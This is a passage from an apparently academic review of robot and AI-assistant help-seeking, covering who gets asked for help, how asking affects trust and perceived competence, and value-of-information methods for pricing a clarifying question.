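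Half of the participants saw the cereal box first. The other half saw it after two worse incidents, in which the robot either threw a foam potato past their shoulder or swung its arm wildly near them, and then either crushed a bag of crisps or knocked the whole shopping bag onto the floor. In the first group, 26 of 32 people helped (81%), compared with 19 of 32 (59%) in the second.

The result only just reached statistical significance, and only the second group got its chance to help at the end of the session, when some people may have been bored or have worked out that the failures were staged. Afterwards, 31 of the 64 participants said they didn't believe the failures were accidents. In the second group, 12 of the 16 people who had seen the crushed crisps helped, compared with 7 of the 16 who had seen the bag fall. This fits the idea that worse damage puts more people off helping, but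 the numbers are too small to establish it.

One participant held back because they were wary of coming within reach of the arms, and another because they thought the robot was doing wrong on purpose. A designer can address the first concern by having the robot stop its arms and say so before it asks for help. After serious damage, the robot should call someone responsible for it, who can check that it is safe, instead of asking a bystander to reach in.

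### Who does the helping

A robot that learns who is helpful will direct most of its requests to those people. Suppose the less helpful, average and more helpful people in the earlier table share a corridor, and all three usually have just enough time to help. A robot that asks whenever the chance of help is above 21% never asks the less helpful person. It asks the average person at about one encounter in three, because asking more often would push that person's chance of agreeing below 21%. It asks the more helpful person every time, since that person still agrees 58% of the time. The more helpful person gets most of the interruptions because they tolerate them, and their colleagues can see that refusing leads to fewer requests.

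Nanavati and colleagues warn that this could put more of the work on women, who tend to be more helpful than men or face stronger expectations that they will be. They suggest a penalty for asking the same person repeatedly. In this example, stopping the robot from asking the third person at every meeting would mean raising the deduction per request from 0.2 to about 0.56, more than half the value of reaching the room. A weekly limit per person is simpler, and it fits Rosenthal and Veloso's finding that recent and frequent requests make people less willing to help. It would also stop a household robot from regularly asking for help from a guest who once freed its stuck cupboard door.

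People in CoBot's building could book the robot, and more than a hundred registered to do so. A pedestrian who frees a delivery robot from a kerb gets nothing in return, while the company saves the cost of sending someone. *Designing help-seeking strategies and affordances for non-humanoid robots in public spaces*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, notes that robots on public roads don't yet seem to commonly ask people nearby for help, although doing so could make recovery much simpler. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work that treats such help as invisible labour. If robots do start asking, the companies that run them will have a financial reason to rely on this unpaid help.

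It would be fairer for the robot to first ask the person who requested the task, then someone who is already doing what it needs, such as riding the lift, and then staff whose job includes looking after it. One of Nanavati and colleagues' players said that the robot should ask only these staff. It should ask other people last and accept their first refusal. A sad face may get the robot more help, but one of Yu and colleagues' participants helped only to make it go away.

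The robot can also reduce how much help it needs. Some of Nanavati and colleagues' players said their help depended on whether the robot would learn from it, but the robot in the game never learned the way to any room. CoBot's floor-number reader is a better model because it permanently removes a question that every helper in the lift would otherwise have to answer.

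## How asking for help changes trust and perceived competence

A robot's request for help can change what people think of it. An owner whose robot asks "Cupboard A or cupboard B?" learns that it doesn't know where the mugs go. She may think it less competent, since a person who had emptied the same dishwasher fifty times would know. Or she may trust it more, because a robot that asks when unsure is less likely to put things in the wrong place.

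Trust matters to designers because it affects how closely people watch the robot. *When To Seek Help* (2024) models people who supervise a robot as it collects objects. When the robot tried a difficult collection by itself, supervisors with high trust let it continue 94% of the time, compared with 43% for those with low trust. On easy collections, nearly everyone let it continue.

Some experiments have found that asking for help increases trust, some that it slightly reduces trust, and others that it has no effect. The results differ partly because the experiments measure different things as "trust" and partly because they compare asking with different alternatives.

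### Trust in ability and trust in honesty

A single question can raise trust in a robot's honesty (confidence that it tells the truth and means well) while lowering trust in its ability (confidence that it can do the job). For example, an owner may fully believe her robot when it says it doesn't know where a bowl goes, and for that reason not let it handle her best glasses.

Psychologists who study work teams similarly distinguish cognitive trust, which comes from evidence of competence, from affective trust, which comes from friendly dealings. Cameron, Loh and colleagues (2016), in *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance*, asked 364 people to rate a robot on 16 words. Ratings of "honest", "honorable", "loyal" and "trustworthy" tended to go together, while "capable", "competent", "confident" and "reliable" formed a separate group. People seem to judge the two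 separately, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

### Asking compared with succeeding, failing or guessing

A robot's request for help can look good or bad depending on what the robot would otherwise have done. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), 11 students supervised a simulated robot that took items from grocery shelves. They also had to keep a cursor inside a moving ball, so they couldn't watch the robot all the time. Each student did 60 trials, half of them hard because an obstacle blocked the robot's path.

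The robot asked the student to steer its arm on about 10% of the easy trials and 30% of the hard ones. Otherwise it tried by itself, and it was set to succeed 96% of the time on easy trials and 75% on hard ones. Students rated their trust on an 11-point scale after every trial.

| What happened | Mean trust, easy | Mean trust, hard | *b*, easy | *b*, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeded by itself | 7.38 | 7.36 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
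| The robot asked for help | 7.30 | 6.98 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| The robot tried by itself and failed | 6.36 | 6.68 | −0.38 | −0.43 |
| The student took over without being asked | 5.00 | 6.29 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Students trusted the robot slightly less after it asked for help than after it succeeded, but more than after it failed. The last row may partly reflect students taking over when they already distrusted the robot.

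The *b* columns come from a model that Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted to the ratings:

new trust = 0.92 × old trust + *b*

The conclusion that asking can repair and increase trust rests on *b* being positive when the robot asks. But the formula also subtracts 8% of the previous trust on every trial, so a request raises trust only if *b* is larger than that loss. On hard trials, this happens when trust is below 0.52 / 0.08, or 6.5. A student's trust that has dropped to 5 after several failures rises to 5.12 when the robot asks, while trust that starts at 8 falls to 7.88. On easy trials the threshold is only about 3.3. Both predictions about asking could therefore be right, for people who start with different levels of trust in the robot.

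Children's trust rose more clearly in an experiment that compared asking with guessing. In *Can You Help Me?*, Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 100 children aged 6 to 10 play a tablet game with a small robot, in which each player searched for gold under a grid of squares. Four times, the robot lost its camera or didn't know which square to pick. It always told the child about the problem, then asked half the children "Can you help me?" and told the other half it would guess.

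On a scale from 0 to 3, children's trust in the robot averaged 2.72 when it asked for help and 2.43 when it guessed, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The questions were about honesty and trustworthiness, so a higher score does not necessarily mean the children thought the robot played well. The two groups did not differ in their judgments of its mental abilities, such as whether it could think and make choices. Flanagan and colleagues do not settle how asking for help affects perceived competence.

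Admitting a limit can't by itself explain the children's higher trust, because both robots admitted theirs. The children may have found it careless to pick a square without being able to see the game. They may also have felt more connected to the robot they had helped, as adults did in a 2025 study that Flanagan and colleagues cite.

For some of the children, the robot also said that its problem made it feel scared or stressed. Asking for help increased children's closeness to the robot only when it expressed these emotions, from 2.06 to 2.56. Children were more eager to play again with an emotional robot that asked for help than with one that guessed. However, Flanagan and colleagues point out that a robot that claims feelings it doesn't have may deceive a child. A plain request was enough to raise trust, so designers can leave out the claims of fear.

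These comparisons suggest that designers should consider what the robot will do if it doesn't ask. If it can do the job reliably, asking won't make an owner who already trusts it think better of it. But the robot should ask if it would otherwise announce a problem and then guess.

### Tasks that look easy

A request for help might do more harm when the task looks easy, because the owner expects any competent robot to manage it. Mangalindan and Srivastava's results don't settle this. In their model, asking adds less to trust on easy trials than on hard ones, as expected. But the average ratings show the opposite: trust after a request was 0.08 lower than after a success on easy trials, and 0.38 lower on hard ones. The model accounts for how much students trusted the robot before each trial, while the averages don't. Both depend on few cases, with only about 33 requests on easy trials across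 all the students and perhaps a dozen failures.

The two methods also give different answers about how likely the robot must be to succeed before trying by itself is better for trust than asking for help.

| Task | From the model | From the average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 56% | 92% |
| Hard | 79% | 44% |

They agree only that a robot does better to ask when its chance of success is below about 44% and to try when it is above about 92%. Between those figures, the designer should decide on other grounds, such as the owner's time and the damage a failure would do. The robot in this experiment asked at random, whether or not it was about to fail. People might think better of a robot that asked only when it needed help.

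A robot can explain why a task that looks easy is hard for it. Cameron and colleagues tested such explanations in 90-second videos of a robot that guides visitors around a building but can't press lift buttons. The robot always asked for help, and depending on the version, it also mentioned a limitation ("I can't quite reach the buttons"), stated its purpose ("to call the lift"), did both, or did neither.

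| Rating | With limitation | Without limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Liking (1 to 5) | 3.77 | 3.24 |
| Unsure why, whether, when or how to help (1 to 7) | 1.87 | 3.52 |
| Willingness to use the robot (1 to 7) | 4.57 | 4.26 |

Neither kind of explanation changed either kind of trust. People liked the robot more when it mentioned its limitation, and that liking seemed to explain their willingness to use it. Stating only a purpose made people slightly less sure what the robot needed, perhaps because a visitor who hears "to call the lift" still doesn't know why the robot isn't calling it.

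The robot that mentioned its limitations was also friendlier. In the lift, for example, it said "good thing you're here to do that for me", so some of the extra liking may come from the compliment. Nobody helped the robot, so despite the paper's title, the study measured willingness to use the robot, not assistance. Cameron and colleagues suggest that people may prefer likable robots to ones that seem more capable, but the study didn't test this because stating a purpose didn't make the robot seem more capable.

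A designer can still use the result, because a few words about a limitation made the request much clearer without reducing trust in the robot's ability. The mug robot could say "I can't tell the white mugs from the cream ones in this light", which tells the owner the specific problem, whereas "I'm not sure" leaves her wondering what else it isn't sure about.

### Whether the help leads to success

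If people judge a robot by results, one that asks for help and then finishes the job should earn more trust than one that gives up. *VADER* (Ahn, Gonzalez Arenas and colleagues, 2024) tested this in an office kitchen with 19 volunteers, one of whom didn't complete the questionnaires. The robot had to clear a table, but two chairs blocked its way. Each volunteer saw a version of the robot that asked for help and always finished the task, and a version that didn't ask and failed.

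Participants agreed more strongly that they had been able to help the robot that asked (4.42 against 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 7). Their ratings of the other seven statements, including two about trusting the robot to accomplish this task and similar ones, did not differ reliably. Ahn and colleagues conclude that asking did not make the robot seem incompetent. But the study had few participants and a strict threshold for significance, so it could easily have missed a modest loss or gain in trust.

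The robot's slowness may have cancelled out the benefit of success. It took over 15 minutes with help, compared with about 5 minutes when it failed, and spent more than 65% of the time waiting for a language model to respond. Participants rated the robot that never asked as slightly better at asking "in a timely fashion", although that difference could be due to chance. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some statements were worded as if the robot would ask, which makes the answers hard to interpret.

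The finding suggests that designers should shorten the time between the help and the result. An owner who moves a chair for the robot and then watches it stand still for several minutes may think her effort was wasted. If the robot needs time to plan, it can plan before asking or say how long it will take.

Asking for help that doesn't solve the problem may be worse than not asking. *Help, Anyone?* (Bajones, Weiss and Vincze, 2016) cites customer service research in which a failed attempt to fix a mistake left people more dissatisfied than the mistake itself. A robot should therefore ask for help that will probably work. If a robot is putting mugs away and the cupboard door sticks again just after the owner frees it, the robot should leave the mugs on the counter and report the problem.

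### Asking the same people again and again

To study repeated requests for help, Bajones and colleagues had 19 pairs of people build Lego models while a robot controlled by a hidden person carried bricks and instructions between them. The robot worked properly for about the first 10 minutes. In the next 20, half of its trips went wrong because it got lost, got stuck or couldn't reach someone. Each time, it explained the problem and asked for a push. In the last 10 minutes it worked properly again.

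In some pairs both people had the same role and built models, while in others one person directed and the other built. The table shows their average ratings after each phase.

| Rating | Roles | Before the failures | During the failures | After the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (1 to 5) | Same | 3.77 | 3.43 | 3.83 |
| | Different | 3.69 | 3.28 | 3.82 |
| Likability (1 to 5) | Same | 4.22 | 4.31 | 4.37 |
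| | Different | 4.10 | 3.87 | 4.29 |
| Robot's contribution (1 to 7) | Same | 5.10 | 4.05 | 5.55 |
| | Different | 4.72 | 3.78 | 4.67 |

In a study by Bajones and colleagues, the robot seemed less intelligent while it kept needing help, but after 10 minutes of good work it seemed as intelligent as before. None of these changes was statistically significant, which they attribute to the small sample. Because the robot asked for help after every failure, the study can't separate the effect of asking from that of failing.

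People met all 112 of the robot's requests for help, about six per pair, although one pair started helping only after the experimenter explained what to do. In 90% of cases, the helper was the person who had last given the robot a command. This supports the rule that a robot should first ask whoever set the task.

Bajones and colleagues noticed that participants soon found the robot's requests for help annoying, especially when it needed a push on its very last trip. Helping the robot successfully had also not persuaded most participants that it could manage alone. When asked whether they would let it move around their home while they were on holiday, 11 of the 38 said yes, 13 said no, and another 11 said they would only if it navigated more reliably or someone else was there.

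The experimenters had also told participants that they were testing the robot's navigation, so some may have expected it to fail. An owner who bought a finished product would probably be less forgiving, and 20 minutes of trouble between two good periods is much milder than months of being asked for the same help. Bajones and colleagues kept failures away from the start and end of the session to avoid damaging overall trust. A designer can similarly give a new robot jobs it can do reliably in its first week, then add jobs that need help once the owner has seen it succeed.

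### Questions that show what the robot has learned

When a robot is learning a task, its questions can make it look more ignorant than it is. The robot Simon's teachers, for example, kept teaching it after it had finished learning. Habibian and colleagues designed a robot that chooses questions partly to correct this impression.

Suppose a robot is learning to put away plates. It already knows that they should go in one stack, but not how high to carry them. To ask about height, it might show its owner one movement that carries the plates low and stacks them, and another that carries them high and leaves them unstacked. Because the movements also differ in stacking, she concludes that the robot hasn't learned about that either.

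Habibian and colleagues score each possible question *Q* by adding two terms:

score(*Q*) = information gained + λ × *b*(*z*)

The information gained is how much the robot expects the owner's answer to reduce its uncertainty about her preferences. The symbol *z* stands for what the robot has learned so far, summarized as the average and spread of each feature of the movements it would now choose. The term *b*(*z*) is the probability the owner would assign to the true *z* based on the last few questions. The designer sets λ to control how much weight is given to revealing the robot's progress. When λ is zero, the robot considers only its own learning.

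To estimate *b*(*z*), the robot assumes that people expect its questions to resemble what it has learned. It compares the average and spread of the features in the question with those in *z*, and a question fits less well as the difference grows:

fit = e^−(distance²)

For the plates, suppose both features run from 0 to 1. The robot would put each plate exactly on the stack, so the plate's distance from the stack is 0 with no spread. It would carry the plates at an average height of 0.5 with a spread of 0.3.

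| The two movements in the question | Distance from the stack (average, spread) | Height (average, spread) | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stack the plates, at heights 0.2 and 0.8 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.3 | 1.00 |
| One stacks at height 0.2, the other misses by 1 at height 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.61 |

The model multiplies the fit of recent questions together, so three misleading questions in a row would lower the combined fit to 0.22. Both questions compare the same two heights, so the robot can ask the clearer one and still get the information it needs. Habibian and colleagues recommend starting with λ = 1 and assuming that people remember at least the last three questions.

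In an online test, 50 people could tell from the revealing questions alone which preferences the robot was sure of. Ten people then taught a real robot arm three tasks, once with revealing questions and once with questions chosen only for the information they would give the robot. They rated the robot's final behaviour about the same in both cases, but found the revealing questions easier to answer.

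A second group of 10 people answered up to 12 questions from the robot and decided when it was ready to work by itself. The robot had usually learned enough after two to four questions. People let it start after about six when the questions revealed what it had learned, but they answered all 12 and never let it start when the questions were chosen only for information. In another task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People who got the revealing questions noticed that it hadn't learned this. With the other questions, people were unsure whether it had learned any of the three preferences, including the two it had learned.

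Habibian and colleagues prove that as the robot learns, its questions shift gradually from gathering information to showing what it knows. The drawback of this method is that an owner who keeps teaching will eventually be answering questions the robot doesn't need answered, which Cakmak and colleagues advise against. The robot could instead put away one plate and say, "This is what I've learned. Shall I do the rest?" This would probably take less of the owner's time, but the studies didn't compare it with revealing questions.

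### When questions earn too much trust

People who trust an assistant more than it deserves stop catching its mistakes, so more trust is not always better. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, two clarifying questions led people to check less and accept more faulty replies, but their reported general trust in the assistant did not change. People's accounts of their own habits were also a poor guide to how carefully they checked, since 143 of the 180 had said that they always or often compared options and checked details when they used AI.

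Zheng and colleagues draw on a theory of conversation in which people use questions and answers to establish that they understand each other well enough to go on. But that understanding doesn't show that the assistant's reply is correct.

An assistant that admits doubt about its answer may have the opposite effect to one that asks questions. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on a language model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. Their own experiment included no expressions of doubt, so it didn't test whether adding one would undo the effect of the questions. Still, people need some help finding mistakes. In a pilot study with 21 people, only six spotted a reply that broke one of their requirements, and only one spotted a factual error. A question such as "Will you fit the lock yourself?" shows interest in the user's wishes, while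 a statement such as "I'm not sure this lock can arrive within a week" tells the user what to check.

People may keep trusting an incompetent robot if it is attentive. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), people had about as much cognitive trust in a very attentive robot that performed poorly as in robots that performed well. The paper argues that older models, in which poor performance lowers trust, need to account for this. Asking about someone's preferences can make a robot seem attentive, so an owner might keep trusting a robot that asks thoughtful questions but puts a third of the mugs in the wrong cupboard.

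A designer can guard against this by giving the owner evidence of the robot's ability that doesn't depend on its manner. After a month, for example, the robot could tell her how many of the mugs it put away she later moved. If she had moved a third of them, she would have good reason to check the cupboards, no matter how much she liked its questions.

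## Putting a price on one question

A robot deciding whether to ask where the mugs go has to weigh seconds of its owner's time, her annoyance and some of her trust against the chance of putting a mug in the wrong cupboard. To compare them, it needs to measure both sides in the same unit, usually task reward, the points a designer awards for a good result. The question price is the number of points the assistant deducts from its own reward for asking one question.

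### The mug question in points

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for putting a mug in the right cupboard and nothing for putting it in the wrong one. The robot estimates a 70% chance that cupboard A is right. If it acts now, it picks A, and its expected score is 0.7 × 10 = 7 points.

If it asks first, the result depends on answer accuracy, *a*, the probability that the owner correctly says where the mug goes. Suppose *a* is 0.9, which is about the accuracy of an owner who listens to 80% of neutral questions and otherwise names a cupboard at random. Four things can then happen.

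| She wants | She says | Probability | Points if the robot does what she says |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 10 |
| A | B | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0 |
| B | B | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 10 |
| B | A | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0 |

If the robot asks, it puts the mug in the right place 90% of the time, so asking is worth 9 points. That is 2 points more than acting at once, and this gain is the question's value of information. For any accuracy *a* of at least 0.7, asking is worth 10*a* points and the gain is 10(*a* − 0.7). The gain falls to 1 point at an accuracy of 0.8 and to zero at 0.7.

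When the owner's replies are less than 0.7 accurate, a reply of "B" is weaker evidence than the robot's own estimate. At an accuracy of 0.6, she says "B" while wanting A in 28% of all cases and while wanting B in only 18%. The robot's best choice is to put the mug in A whatever she says, which earns 7 points, the same as not asking.

The same steps work for any question *Q*:

VOI(*Q*) = Σ P(*y*) × V(*y*) − V(now)

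Here *y* is a possible answer and P(*y*) is the probability of hearing it. V(*y*) is the expected value of the assistant's best action after that answer, and V(now) is the expected value of its best action without asking. The assistant should ask if VOI(*Q*) is higher than the question price. At a price of 1.5, the mug question is worth asking if 10(*a* − 0.7) is more than 1.5, so the owner's accuracy *a* must exceed 0.85. If she is right only 80% of the time, the robot should use cupboard A without asking.

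People also ignore some questions. Suppose the owner replies to 70% of them. The full price still applies when she doesn't reply, because she has heard the chime and lost her place. The gain falls to 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points, so at a price of 1.5 the robot shouldn't ask even an owner who is right 90% of the time. Asking would be worthwhile only if she replied at least 75% of the time or was right more than 91% of the time.

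Assuming that an ignored question costs as much as an answered one is pessimistic. Wang and colleagues' model assigns separate costs to noticing a question and answering it. If noticing costs the owner 0.5 points and a full exchange costs 1.5, the average cost is 1.2, and the robot should ask after all.

### How the threshold moves

The value of the question also depends on how sure the robot already is. The gains below assume an accuracy of 0.9 and 10 points at stake.

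| Chance that she wants cupboard A | Gain from asking |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 60% | 3 |
| 70% | 2 |
| 75% | 1.5 |
| 85% | 0.5 |
| 90% or more | 0 |

At a price of 1.5, the robot should ask when the chance of A is between 25% and 75%. This puts numbers on the middle range that Horvitz described for LookOut. If the robot is holding a medicine bottle, and putting it in the right place is worth 100 points, it should ask up to a confidence of 88.5%. For a tea towel worth 4 points, it should ask only when its confidence is below 52.5%.

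Many designers use a simpler rule, in which the assistant asks whenever its confidence is below a fixed level. A level of 75% is right for the mugs, but it would make the robot ask too often about tea towels and too rarely about medicine. The level would also have to change if the owner's replies became less reliable.

### Why information gain asks too much

An assistant that uses expected information gain to decide whether to ask a question asks too many, because that measure includes neither the stakes nor the interruption cost. The table compares expected information gain with value of information for the mug question.

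| Answer accuracy | Information gain (bits) | Value of information (points) | After a price of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 2 | +0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 3 | +1.5 |

Information gain is positive in every row, including the first two, where no reply could change what the robot does. At an accuracy of 0.9, it is 0.46 bits for both a tea towel and a medicine bottle. A robot that asks until it is nearly certain will therefore keep asking after the answers have stopped being useful.

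Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of value of information, in which the assistant is rewarded only for being sure of what the user wants and asking questions carries no penalty. Subtracting a penalty for each question from the information gain helps a little, but someone still has to decide how much reward a bit of information is worth, and the answer is different for every task.

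### Two assistants that calculate the value of a question

The probabilities for the mugs fit in a small table, but a request such as "book me a flight" has too many possible meanings for that. Two research groups in 2026 therefore had language models estimate each part of the formula.

| Part of the calculation | Dong and colleagues | Nguyen-Hien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Probabilities that the model assigns to a fixed list, such as 100 animals | Five guesses at what the user means, in plain language, each with a weight |
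| Imagined answers | The model answers each candidate question as if each item on the list were the right one | The model plays a user with each of the five meanings and answers up to five candidate questions |
| Value after an answer | Reward for the best final choice, using probabilities that the model states again after the imagined answer | A score from 0 to 1 for how well the assistant's next reply would suit each meaning |
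| Price | A fixed amount per question | Free up to a word limit, or a small fixed amount |

Both methods look only one question ahead. They estimate how much the assistant would gain by asking each candidate question and then acting, check whether the best question's gain outweighs the penalty for asking it, and repeat the calculation after the reply.

Dong and colleagues compared their rule with a 90% confidence threshold in their animal and medical guessing games, at a price of 0.05 per question. In the animal game, the rule stopped after eight questions because the next one was worth no more than its price, and it correctly guessed an alpaca. The threshold would have continued until the seventeenth question. In the medical game, with ten times as many points at stake, the threshold stopped after nine questions with the wrong disease, while the next question was still worth 0.70. The rule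 continued to the thirteenth question and got the diagnosis right. The two dialogues are hand-picked, but they show how the rule can stop earlier than a fixed threshold when the stakes are low and later when they are high.

The averages are less one-sided. Dong and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mixture of the two games at five prices. At each price, they compared their rule with the best of several alternatives tuned for that price.

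| Price per question | Score with the value-of-information rule | Score of the best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

At the highest price, never asking was the best alternative to the rule. If the rule's estimates were right, it would do at least as well as never asking on average, since it asks only when a question's estimated value exceeds its price. Its score of −0.96 therefore suggests that it overestimated the value of the answers. One likely cause is that it picks the candidate question with the highest estimated value, which favours questions whose value is overestimated.

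Dong and colleagues report that their rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but some of their detailed results are weaker. In a second set of results for the same model and the same mixture, the rule's lead at a price of 0.05 was 0.26 points instead of 1.36. With GPT-4.1 at a price of 0.01, always asking up to 20 questions scored 14.40 and the rule scored 14.14, which is unsurprising at such a low price. In an online shopping task at a price of 0.05, never asking scored 0.54 and the rule scored 0.52. The rule did best on a task of predicting which flight a person would choose. At a price of 0.01, it earned as much reward there with 1.5 questions as a fixed routine did with four.

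The method needs no confidence threshold, but the researchers chose the price of a question, and that price determines how often the assistant asks. The paper still describes the method as free of parameters.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set the penalty for long messages by stating how many words she is willing to read and to write in each one. Messages within this allowance have no penalty. Beyond it, the penalty rises in proportion to the extra words, reaching 1 (the value of a perfect answer) at twice the allowance. With an allowance of 100 words for reading, a 150-word question has a penalty of 0.5.

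A word allowance is easy for a user to understand, but it doesn't account for the interruption itself. Under a 100-word allowance, the 28-word version of the mug question would carry no penalty, and neither would any of ten more like it. The allowance suits a chat in which the user is already waiting for a reply. For an owner who is writing a letter, it also needs a fixed penalty for each interruption.

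The researchers tested the method on ambiguous factual questions with simulated users. The next table gives results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, when the conversation ended with the assistant's answer. Correctness is scored from 0 to 1.

| Method | Questions asked | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| Value of information, smallest allowance | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| Value of information, largest allowance | 5.6 | 0.553 |
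| Information gain, smallest allowance | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| Information gain, largest allowance | 9.1 | 0.536 |

The version that used information gain subtracted the same penalties for words, but it asked nine questions and gave a slightly worse answer than the other version gave after two.

A designer can also use the second and third rows to estimate how much each question is worth. The first two questions raised correctness by about 0.022 each, and the next 3.6 by about 0.004 each. The assistant should therefore ask about two questions if the user would give up 0.01 of correctness to avoid each one, and none if the user would give up 0.03. These figures are rough because the scores are close together.

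On the household tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a fixed penalty of 0.0005 per question, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. They set it that low because the methods they compared against did not account for such a penalty. A hundred questions would lower the score by only 0.05, so the assistant's restraint came from its estimate that most questions would change nothing. A real owner would probably want a higher penalty and even fewer questions.

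Neither method accounts for the chance that the user answers carelessly, although people's answers can get worse as questions accumulate. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested an inattentive user, who replied to a fifth of the questions with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess." Their method still gave the most correct answers when the assistant's reply ended the conversation. But those remarks are easy to recognise as non-answers. The researchers didn't test careless replies that look like real answers, such as a confident "A" from someone who wasn't listening, which do more damage.

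### More than one question, and more than one mug

An assistant that looks only one question ahead can ask too few questions. Suppose the owner asks the robot to bring her mug, which is one of eight on the shelf, and bringing the right one earns 10 points. Each question halves the possibilities and deducts 2 points, and her answers are always right.

| Question | Chance of picking the right mug | Gain from this question |
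|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8 | |
| First | 1 in 4 | 1.25 |
| Second | 1 in 2 | 2.5 |
| Third | Certain | 5 |

The first question gains fewer points than are deducted for asking it, so a robot that looks only one step ahead picks a mug at random. All three questions together gain 8.75 points, with 6 deducted for asking them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name this one-step lookahead as a limitation of their method. A designer can reduce the problem by having the assistant also compare the total gain from a short series of questions with the total deduction, at least when the first question narrows the options without settling the choice.

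An answer can also be useful after the current task. Krueger, Leike and colleagues (2016) studied a general form of this problem in *Active Reinforcement Learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program sees the reward for each action and learns from it. In their version, the program still earns the reward but must accept a deduction from its total to see the amount. An observation is worth the deduction if it will improve enough later choices. The exact value of an observation is too hard to compute even when the program only chooses repeatedly among several slot machines, so the researchers tested rules of thumb.

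Suppose the mug robot loses 5 points for asking a question and gains 2 points for each mug the answer helps it put away. Asking loses 3 points overall if the answer applies to one mug, but gains 1 point if it applies to three. The robot should therefore accept a larger penalty to learn a rule in its first week than in the last week before its owner moves house, when it has few mugs left to put away.

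This calculation favours early questions and can easily overstate their value. The robot has to be fairly sure that the answer will still hold later and that it can recognise the cases the answer covers. The answer "everyday things near the kettle" is very useful only if the robot knows which things the owner uses every day.

### Where the price comes from

The most direct method is to compare the time a question takes from the owner with the time she would lose to a mistake. In the earlier cost sheet, the mug question takes about 11 seconds if the robot interrupts her mid-sentence and 7 seconds if it waits until she has finished the letter. If she spends 20 seconds looking for a misplaced mug, 10 points represent 20 seconds, so asking uses up 5.5 points mid-sentence or 3.5 points afterwards. Even a perfect answer gains only 3 points, so on time alone the robot shouldn't ask about a single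 mug. If one answer covers all eight mugs on the tray and she is right 90% of the time, the gain is 16 points and the robot should ask.

Running the same arithmetic backwards shows whether a price is plausible. A price of 1.5 points for an 11-second question implies that a misplaced mug is as bad for the owner as losing about 73 seconds. That is too high for most mugs, though it might be right for the only one that fits her coffee machine.

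Measuring interruptions in time leaves out annoyance and trust, so a second method tries to include them by asking people how much they would pay to avoid being interrupted. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, Horvitz and Apacible (2003) asked users for a dollar amount for each kind of interruption in each kind of situation. Decision analysts have long used such amounts in medicine, and Horvitz and Apacible report that users were comfortable giving them. In an example from their alerting system, the costliest interruption was a phone call, followed by a pager, a full on-screen alert with a chime, a small alert with a chime, and the same two alerts without the chime. This order suggests that turning off the mug robot's chime would lower the price of an interruption more than shrinking its message would.

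*Bayesphone* (2005) applied the method to phone calls. Users said how many dollars they would pay to avoid a ringing phone during periods of high, medium and low interruption cost, and marked which meetings in their calendars belonged to each. An assistant with calendar access could collect prices for a whole week this way without interrupting anyone during that week.

Stated amounts have a weakness, since nobody has to pay them. Horvitz and Apacible tested how well their system predicted when users were busy, but not whether the dollar amounts matched what users would give up in practice. The designer also needs a dollar value for the task, and an owner who would pay a dollar to avoid one interruption may not know what a correctly placed mug is worth to her.

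The third method infers the price from people's choices, without using money. A designer could ask the owner to compare two robots before either one interrupts her. One never asks and puts seven mugs in ten in the right cupboard, while the other asks about all ten and gets nine right. The second robot scores 20 points higher but asks ten questions, so her price is below 2 points per question if she prefers it and above 2 if she prefers the first. Repeating the comparison with the second robot getting eight mugs right shows whether her price is below 1, and a few such choices are enough to bracket it.

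Everyday behaviour gives similar evidence. In *BusyBody*, Horvitz, Koch and Apacible (2004) suggest a slider that sets how costly an interruption may be before the computer holds a message back. The user never sees a dollar amount. She moves the slider when she gets too many messages or misses one she wanted, and its final position shows roughly where the two problems balance.

People's choices reflect how useful they believe a question is as well as how much it disrupts them. Many Claude Code users have turned off its approval prompts. They may find the prompts very disruptive, or they may underestimate how often a prompt would stop something harmful. The testers who approved a planted dangerous command are a reason to suspect that some users underestimate this. An assistant that treated every switched-off prompt as proof that the user finds questions very disruptive would stop asking the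 people who misjudge the risk.

### Different prices for different questions and people

Assigning every question the same price is convenient but usually wrong. *Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs* (Settles, Craven and Friedland, 2008) studied programs that choose which examples a person should label. Most such programs had treated every label as equally costly. In some of the four labelling jobs studied, the time per item varied a great deal and also depended on who did the labelling. A program that ignored these differences could do no better than one that picked items at random, because the items it rated most informative could also be the slowest to label. The study also found that a program could sometimes predict the labelling time after seeing only a few examples.

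The mug robot can apply this by subtracting a penalty for answering time from each question's value and asking the question with the highest result. When people taught the robot Simon, they needed about 3 seconds to answer a yes-or-no question about one action and 24 seconds to demonstrate it. Suppose a demonstration is worth 4 points, a yes-or-no answer is worth 2, and each second subtracts 0.15. The demonstration then loses 3.6 points and the yes-or-no answer about 0.5, leaving 0.4 and about 1.5, so the robot should ask the yes-or-no question.

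The price also depends on what the person is doing, which the assistant can only estimate. Horvitz and Apacible weight the price in each situation by its probability:

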